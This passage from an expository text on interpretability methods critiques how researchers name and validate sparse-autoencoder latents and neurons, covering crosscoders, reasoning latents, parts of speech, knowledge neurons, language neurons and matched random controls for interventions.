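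- **Reconstruction ratio:** the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction. A high ratio indicates Latent Decoupling, because other latents are supplying the concept for the base model.

In the simplified case, β is 0.3/0.6 for the base model's error and 1/0.6 for the chat model's. The error ratio is therefore 0.3, which equals the concept's relative strength in the base model.

Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents and doesn't penalize length. Splitting a shared concept now has a cost, because it uses up two active latents where one would do. The table gives the number of latents that met the norm rule in five pairs of models, and the percentage of these that were false, meaning that the diagnostics gave a ratio above 0.6:

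| What further training added | L1: latents found | L1: false | BatchTopK: latents found | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (Gemma 2 2B) | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Chat (Llama 3.1 8B) | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Chat (Llama 3.2 1B) | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Medicine (Gemma 2 2B) | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Reasoning (Qwen 1.5B) | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

Retraining with another seed would probably not have revealed the problem, because the L1 penalty favors false members in every crosscoder trained with it. Minder and colleagues found similar signs of both errors in an L1 crosscoder that another group had trained independently on the same models. A refit tests a category only against the choices it changes, so researchers should vary the choice they suspect, in this case the L1 penalty.

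The count of 134 is not a good estimate of what chat training added to Gemma either. Minder and colleagues examined the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest norm values, most of which fell short of the chat-only cut-off. Both ratios were below 0.6 for 2,035 of these latents and below 0.2 for 301. For the L1 crosscoder, the figures were 982 and 13. The BatchTopK crosscoder found more chat-specific latents at either limit, but the number depends so much on the limit that it is meaningful only when the limit is specified.

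The content of the category held up much better. The 134 latents included ones for requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and requests for information the model doesn't have. About 40 percent were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. When Minder and colleagues added the latent for harmful requests to the model's activations and asked how to make cheese, the model first refused to give instructions, citing safety.

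They also tested whether chat-specific latents account for the difference in behavior. They added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the normal chat model's. With BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest norm values closed 50 percent of the gap over the first few tokens of a reply, and the other half closed 6 percent. With L1, the two diagnostics identified the more important latents, but the norm values did not. Adding all the latents closed 78 percent of the gap for both crosscoders. The two dictionaries therefore captured about the same amount of the difference between the models, and the L1 penalty had mainly made norm values unreliable for finding the latents that capture it.

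Even the surviving latents may not represent concepts that chat training created. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new places. In the L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly the same direction. In about 60 percent of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly on different texts, so both models may have the same concept and differ only in when they use it.

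## Testing category names with counterexamples and interventions

A group of latents can be distinct from the others and reappear with every random seed, yet still have the wrong name. Researchers can test the name by looking for texts on which the latents' activity doesn't fit it, or by changing that activity and checking whether the model's output changes as the name implies.

### How researchers pick reasoning latents

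As in earlier studies, Ma and colleagues began by comparing texts that contain reasoning with texts that mostly don't. The reasoning texts were written-out solutions to hard mathematics problems or step-by-step answers to general questions, and the comparison texts came from a large collection of general web text. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 passages of 64 tokens from each source and recorded each latent's highest activation in each passage. For each latent, they then computed Cohen's d, which works like the index for face units. It is the difference between the latent's averages for the two kinds of text, divided by their pooled standard deviation. They kept the 100 latents with the highest d as candidates, and repeated the procedure for 22 combinations of model, layer, reasoning texts and ranking method.

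The candidates were weak detectors from the start. Ma and colleagues also ranked the latents in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model, by AUROC, and the best 100 averaged only 0.67. A typical candidate would therefore be more active on a random reasoning passage than on a random web passage only about two times in three. The choice of candidates also depended heavily on the texts used to select them. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates from the mathematics solutions were also among the 100 from the general questions, although a latent for reasoning in general should be on both lists.

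Ma and colleagues call a latent a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- It is reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text.
- It stays inactive on text that merely borrows the phrases of reasoning, such as "let us consider".
- Its activity stays about the same when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

All of these concern the texts that activate a latent, not what the model does with it.

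### Inserting a few words

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each candidate was most active and inserted three of them into ordinary passages. They put the tokens at the start, spread them through the text, or used them to replace other words. In other versions they inserted pairs or triples of tokens, or kept the words that usually come before them. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and classified each latent by the method with the largest effect. The last column gives the range over the 14 main combinations:

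| Class | Cohen's d | p | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | at least 0.8 | below 0.01 | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | below 0.01 | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.05 | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 0.05 or above, or any | 10–55% |

Between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes. Chance can't explain even the weak effects. With 500 passages per condition, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so a d of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero. At that threshold, trying eight insertion methods would produce less than one false positive per 100 latents. But many effects are small, and their size depends on the model. In two older Gemma 2 models, only 1 to 8 percent of the candidates were fully token-driven.

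Ma and colleagues also compared activations on the altered passages with those on real reasoning text, using layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B and the mathematics solutions. The inserted words raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, compared with 558 on reasoning text, which they describe as parity. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. A few very active latents evidently dominate the mean. For more typical latents, the inserted words seem to account for only about a third of the difference between the unaltered passages and reasoning text.

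Inserting any words can disturb a passage. In the same combination, putting the tokens at the start was the most effective method for 70 percent of the latents, so part of the response could be to an odd beginning. Inserting another latent's top tokens would show how much of the response depends on the particular words, just as swapping labels shows how much of a score depends on the particular label.

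### Searching for counterexamples

A latent might respond to a longer pattern of wording that a few inserted tokens can't reproduce. Ma and colleagues therefore used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples for up to 20 context-dependent latents in each combination. They gave Gemini each latent's top tokens and some reasoning passages that activated it, and Gemini proposed a pattern that the latent might respond to. In each round, Gemini wrote five passages with the pattern but without reasoning, and reworded reasoning passages in five ways to remove the pattern but keep the meaning.

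A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it raised the latent's activation above half of its maximum on the reasoning texts. A reworded passage counted if the activation stayed below 5 percent of that maximum. The search ended when Gemini had three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then gave a verdict on the latent.

None of the 248 latents in the main experiments passed, nor did any of 117 from three other models. Some of the counterexamples are convincing. For example, one latent was strongly active when a narrator "thoroughly" inspected storage tanks to serve a colony "effectively", and inactive on a reworded subtraction problem about stickers. It seems to respond to a first-person style full of such adverbs, whatever the subject.

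### Whether any single latent could pass

The rules are strict enough that a fairly good latent would fail. For example, if a latent responded correctly to 80 percent of Gemini's passages of each kind, Gemini would almost certainly find three errors of each kind after writing 50 passages of each over ten rounds. A result of zero out of 248 is therefore compatible with latents that respond correctly most of the time, even to passages written to cause errors.

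The speed of the searches is stronger evidence. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 latents, and 75 percent of these searches ended within two rounds, after ten passages of each kind. If errors are independent and occur at the same rate e for both kinds, the probability of this is

$$\left(1 - \sum_{j=0}^{2} \binom{10}{j} e^j (1-e)^{10-j}\right)^2$$

This is about 10 percent when e is 0.2 and reaches 75 percent when e is about 0.42. Roughly four in ten of Gemini's attempts must have succeeded, so these latents had more than a few rare exceptions.

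Not every success was a real counterexample, though. One passage "without reasoning" told tourists how to reach a ruined temple by crossing the jungle and then an old bridge. Another set out a plan for reviewing a novel. Working out the steps towards a goal is arguably reasoning, so a latent that responds to it may be correctly named. Some rewordings removed the reasoning along with the style. One only stated that healthcare benefits from machine learning and listed some uses, so a reasoning latent should be inactive on it.

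People who don't know how active the latent was could judge whether each passage contains reasoning. Researchers could also run the search on a planted unit, such as the probability that a language model assigns to "yes" when asked whether a passage draws an inference. If Gemini rejected that unit too, the criteria would be too strict to reveal anything about SAE latents.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by this kind of contrast. They allow that a model's reasoning may be spread across many latents, or that one latent may respond to both a cue and the reasoning that goes with it. Some of the token-driven latents may be of this mixed type, because the counterexample search did not include them. Inserting "therefore" can activate a latent that would also respond to an inference without the word.

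### Whether a cue can be part of reasoning

Ma and colleagues explain their results by the argument described earlier, that sparsity makes an SAE keep a constant cue and drop variable content. They prove a similar result for TopK SAEs. If the wording and ordering of the reasoning vary evenly over k − 1 directions, and the SAE can use only K latents at a time, the expected share of this variation that it keeps is at most

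$$\frac{K}{k-1}\bigl(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\bigr)$$

With 1,000 directions and five active latents, the limit is about 9 percent.

In both proofs, however, the cue is a direction that all the reasoning passages share, and it need not represent a word. If the model had a direction that was active whenever it drew an inference, an SAE would keep that direction for the same reason that it keeps "wait". The proofs assume that reasoning has no such direction, so they explain why an SAE would favor cues if reasoning is spread out, but they can't show that it is.

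A cue can also contribute to reasoning. Each word a model writes while reasoning affects the words that follow, and "wait" may lead it to go back and check a step. A latent that makes the model write "wait" could therefore change its answers even if the latent responds only to words. Ma and colleagues accept that wording is part of how models express reasoning, but they reply that the rest of the model does the checking, so the latent itself doesn't represent it. On that view, "promotes the word *wait*" is the right name for the latent, even though the latent's effect matters to the model's behavior.

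They also steered Gemma 3 12B with their three top candidates from the mathematics solutions, adding each to the model's activations at twice the candidate's maximum on reasoning text while the model took two tests. Accuracy on competition mathematics was 26.7 percent without steering and 20.0, 10.0 and 26.7 percent with it. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions was 37.9 percent without steering and 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent with it. They call these changes minimal in their abstract, but 13.6 percent is well below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer. Adding any direction at that strength might have the same effect, and they did not test random directions for comparison, so the drop is not evidence for or against the candidates having a role in reasoning.

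### Parts of speech in SAE latents

Grammatical categories are easier to test because linguists have already marked them in large collections of text. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used English texts in which every word belongs to one of 17 classes, such as noun, determiner or punctuation. They ran the texts through Llama 3 8B and an SAE with about 131,000 latents, and trained a classifier to recognize each class from the latents. For each class, they kept just enough of the top-ranked latents that 95 percent of the class's words activated at least one of them. Across all classes, they kept 498 different latents.

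They then trained classifiers to choose among all 17 classes and compared several versions:

| What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The 498 selected latents | 0.87 |
| The same number, half of them random | 0.69 |
| The same number, all random | 0.24 |
| All latents | 0.88 |
| All latents, with a random class for each word | 0.54 |
| The layer's activations, without an SAE | 0.92 |
| The token embeddings alone | 0.88 |

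For the random-class control, Bondielli and colleagues gave each distinct word an arbitrary class that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A classifier can learn such classes only by memorizing words. It did surprisingly well, but real parts of speech were much easier to learn, and Bondielli and colleagues conclude that word identity plays only a minor role.

However, a classifier given only embeddings, which contain no information about context, did as well as the one given all the SAE's latents. Embeddings also place similar words close together, which helps a classifier learn real parts of speech but not arbitrary classes. The random-class control therefore underestimates how much a classifier can infer from words alone. Words like "drink", which can be a noun or a verb, would make a better test, because a classifier can tell their part of speech only from context.

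For most classes, at least one latent in the group was still active on about 95 percent of the class's words in new text. But on a typical word, two or three groups for other classes were also active. Bondielli and colleagues also noticed that some latents in the pronoun group were active on "I" only because it was the first word of their test sentences. When they put "1." at the front, these latents became active on the numeral instead, which showed that "pronoun" was the wrong name for them.

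Parts of speech did better than reasoning partly because the standard was easier. Ma and colleagues required a single latent to withstand inputs designed to make it misfire, while Bondielli and colleagues accepted groups of latents that overlap and contain errors. Many of the part-of-speech latents would fail the stricter test, and a group of Ma and colleagues' candidate latents might recognize reasoning passages quite well.

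### What to match in a control for interventions

Bondielli and colleagues point out that a classifier's weights are not evidence that the model uses the latents. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the latents' activity. They also need to change random units for comparison, because a change to almost any part of a network will have some effect. Huang and colleagues made such a comparison and found that, on most tasks, the neurons picked out by GPT-4's labels mattered no more than random ones.

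The random units have to be similar to the named ones in several ways. For small changes, the effect on an output m, such as the model's preference for one answer over another, is approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\,\delta_i$$

Here a_i is the activation of unit i, δ_i is the change researchers make to it, and the derivative is the output's sensitivity to that unit. A claim that the named units have a special role is a claim about sensitivity. If the named units also undergo larger changes than the random ones, the comparison confounds sensitivity with the size of the change.

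In an invented example, researchers compare the effects of setting two groups of 50 latents to zero. The reasoning latents are active on 20 percent of tokens, with an average activation of 5 when active. The randomly chosen latents are active on 0.5 percent of tokens, with an average of 1. The average total change per token is 50 × 0.2 × 5 = 50 for the reasoning latents and 50 × 0.005 × 1 = 0.25 for the random ones. The reasoning latents could therefore have 200 times the effect even if they were no more important to the model per unit of change. Bondielli and colleagues' random latents probably had a similar disadvantage as inputs to the classifier, since most latents in a large dictionary are rarely active.

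Setting a unit to zero changes it by the size of its activation, so random units matched on activation size change by the same amount. If the intervention moves units to some other value, researchers have to match the distance moved. For latents, they should also account for the length of the dictionary direction, since a longer one changes the layer more. The random units should come from the same layers too, because later layers can compensate for an early change, but few layers remain to correct one made just before the output.

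Control latents can match the labeled ones in activation size and still differ in another way that affects the result. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) studied whether medical latents activate similarly on a patient's case when the answer must be multiple choice and when it can be free text. Medical latents changed less between the two formats than random latents with similar activation sizes did, and the difference persisted over 1,000 random draws. But the medical latents were almost always most active in the description of the case, while the random ones peaked in the multiple-choice instructions, which only one format includes. The description came first and was identical in both formats, so activations there could hardly differ. When the comparison was limited to the description, the random latents were about as stable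 as the medical ones.

### Knowledge neurons

The term "knowledge neuron" comes from Dai and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that a language model stores a fact, such as the capital of Canada, in a handful of neurons. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, tested the name by applying the same method to grammar. The method gives each neuron a score for its contribution to the probability P of the correct word:

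$$\alpha_i = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\gamma$$

Here w̄_i is the neuron's normal activation. The integral raises the activation gradually from zero to this value and adds up the effect on P. Niu and colleagues kept neurons that scored at least 20 percent of the maximum in at least 70 percent of the prompts, then adjusted the 70 percent threshold until two to five neurons remained. The small number of neurons is therefore partly a result of the method, just as k-means returns as many clusters as the researcher requests.

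The method found two neurons in BERT for the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those". It found one, the plural neuron, for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those". It found the other for 93 percent of the pairings with "this" and 75 percent of the pairings with "that". When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, plural words such as "both" and "several" became less likely and most singular words became more likely, although the search had used only the four demonstratives.

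The neuron looks like a detector of grammatical number, but setting it to zero also made "scattered" less likely. Grammar allows "scattered" with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", although it appears more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron follows which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

The intervention shifted probabilities but seldom changed which word the model preferred. In the most affected test, BERT's accuracy fell from 100 to 94.8 percent. For facts, the paper cites other researchers' results, in which editing the selected neurons produced the intended answer 2 to 48 percent of the time.

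They also examined ROME, a related method that edits a model's weights and changed the intended answer in over 96 percent of cases. After an edit to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model gave "lawyer" as the person to see for a toothache but still gave "dentist" for tooth pain. The edit had changed a link between particular words. Someone who believed the new fact would have applied it to both wordings.

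These results count against "knowledge" as a name, but some are stronger evidence than others. Finding grammar with the same method doesn't show that the neurons for facts store something else, since a model could store both in the same way. The failure to change most answers is also ambiguous because, as in Luo and colleagues' test with spatial units, other neurons may have supplied the missing information. The failures with reworded prompts are better evidence because they show directly that the edits affected less than the name implies.

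### Language-specific neurons

Multilingual models contain neurons that behave differently in different languages. The experiments in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared each neuron's activations on text in seven languages. For two languages with activation distributions p and q, the overlap is

$$\int \min\bigl(p(v),\, q(v)\bigr)\, dv$$

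The overlap measure is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. The experimenters selected neurons for which one language, or a small group of languages, had little overlap with the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, 2,972 of about 458,000 neurons were specific to a single language.

They then replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average over the other languages. On text in the neuron's own language, the model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct next token) rose by an average of 1.198, so the probability typically fell to about 30 percent of its previous value. On text in other languages, the loss rose by only 0.006.

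The method selects neurons because their activations differ between languages, so the intervention is certain to move them a long way. The control therefore used random neurons from the same layers and moved each one by the same number of standard deviations, usually about two. This raised the loss by 0.013, about 1 percent of the effect of the selected neurons, and the rise was equal in all languages. In a second model, the loss rose by 0.010 for the random neurons and 1.395 for the selected ones.

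Two standard deviations can be a small change for one neuron and a large one for another, so the control doesn't fully match the size of the change. But size is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. The experimenters also selected the same number of neurons by a measure that favors those with the largest variation. These neurons moved further but did less damage, and the loss in the target language rose by only 0.62.

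For English, the result depended heavily on the intervention. Setting the 188 English neurons to zero raised the loss by 0.011, while setting them to their average for other languages raised it by 1.466. These neurons are already close to zero on English text, so setting them to zero hardly changes them. Researchers who tried only zero would have concluded that the model doesn't use these neurons.

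Chinese was an exception. The model had only 27 neurons specific to Chinese, and replacing their activations had almost no effect. Another 232 neurons responded to both Chinese and Japanese, and replacing their activations raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. If the researchers had left Japanese out of their seven languages, many of these shared neurons would probably have counted as Chinese neurons. The intervention supports the claim that the model uses the shared neurons for Chinese, but whether they count as specific to Chinese depends on which other languages are tested.

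### Effects that are not unique to the named units

Goodfire, an interpretability company, published an intervention on a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons in a language model. It asked the model who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, and the model answered "Scar". When Goodfire removed the 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the main character. The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, compared with 0.91 when Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

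In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) investigated how much such a result reveals, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

In one experiment, a model chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect, because the values barely differed between questions. Neurons whose activity is nearly the same for Paris and Stockholm can't carry information about which city is right, so "capital-city neurons" would be a misleading name. The task depended on them for some other reason, perhaps to produce an answer in the right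 format, and the random control couldn't distinguish that role from identifying the capital.

Yavuz then gave three models questions like the *Lion King* one, which require an intermediate step. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". This worked for 28 of the 32 questions the models had answered correctly, but never with random neurons. Copying activations from an unrelated question still had about half the effect, so a large part of the change came from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying the intermediate one.

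Changing the preference rarely required all 12 neurons, and in the *Lion King* case four were enough in one model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference. This was more common when the model's original answer had lower confidence, though Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the data.

Simple addition would produce the same pattern. In an invented example, each of 12 neurons reduces the model's preference for the right answer by 0.5. If the preference starts at 2, any five neurons can reverse it, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If it starts at 4, reversing it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The neurons are the same in both cases, so whether a set looks unique can depend on the question. Neurons outside the group of 12 may provide more alternatives.

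### Intervening on the counterexamples

An intervention with matched controls can show that the model uses a group of units, and for which texts, but it can't by itself show that the group's name is right. For example, latents named "reasoning" might respond only to the word "therefore". Reasoning text contains many such cues, so suppressing these latents could still harm predictions on that text far more than suppressing matched random latents would.

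Researchers can separate these possibilities by intervening on counterexamples. In the invented example, they write four kinds of passage, with and without inference and with and without the usual cues. They set the 50 reasoning latents to zero and measure how much the model's loss rises on each kind. They then do the same with 99 random sets of 50 latents from the same SAE, matched for activation and size of change:

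| Passages (invented example) | Rise in loss, reasoning latents | Average rise, matched random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Inference and cues | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Inference without cues | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Cues without inference | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Neither | 0.03 | 0.03 |

On passages with cues, none of the random sets has as large an effect as the reasoning latents, which gives a p-value of 0.01. Comparing the rows shows that the model relies on these latents when it processes the cue words, whether or not there is any inference. Researchers who tested only ordinary reasoning text, which has both inference and cues, would have found a tenfold difference and taken it to confirm the name.

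If the results in the middle two rows were swapped, "reasoning" would be a much better name. Even then, the model could have other latents that do the same job, so the researchers could not call these 50 its only reasoning latents.
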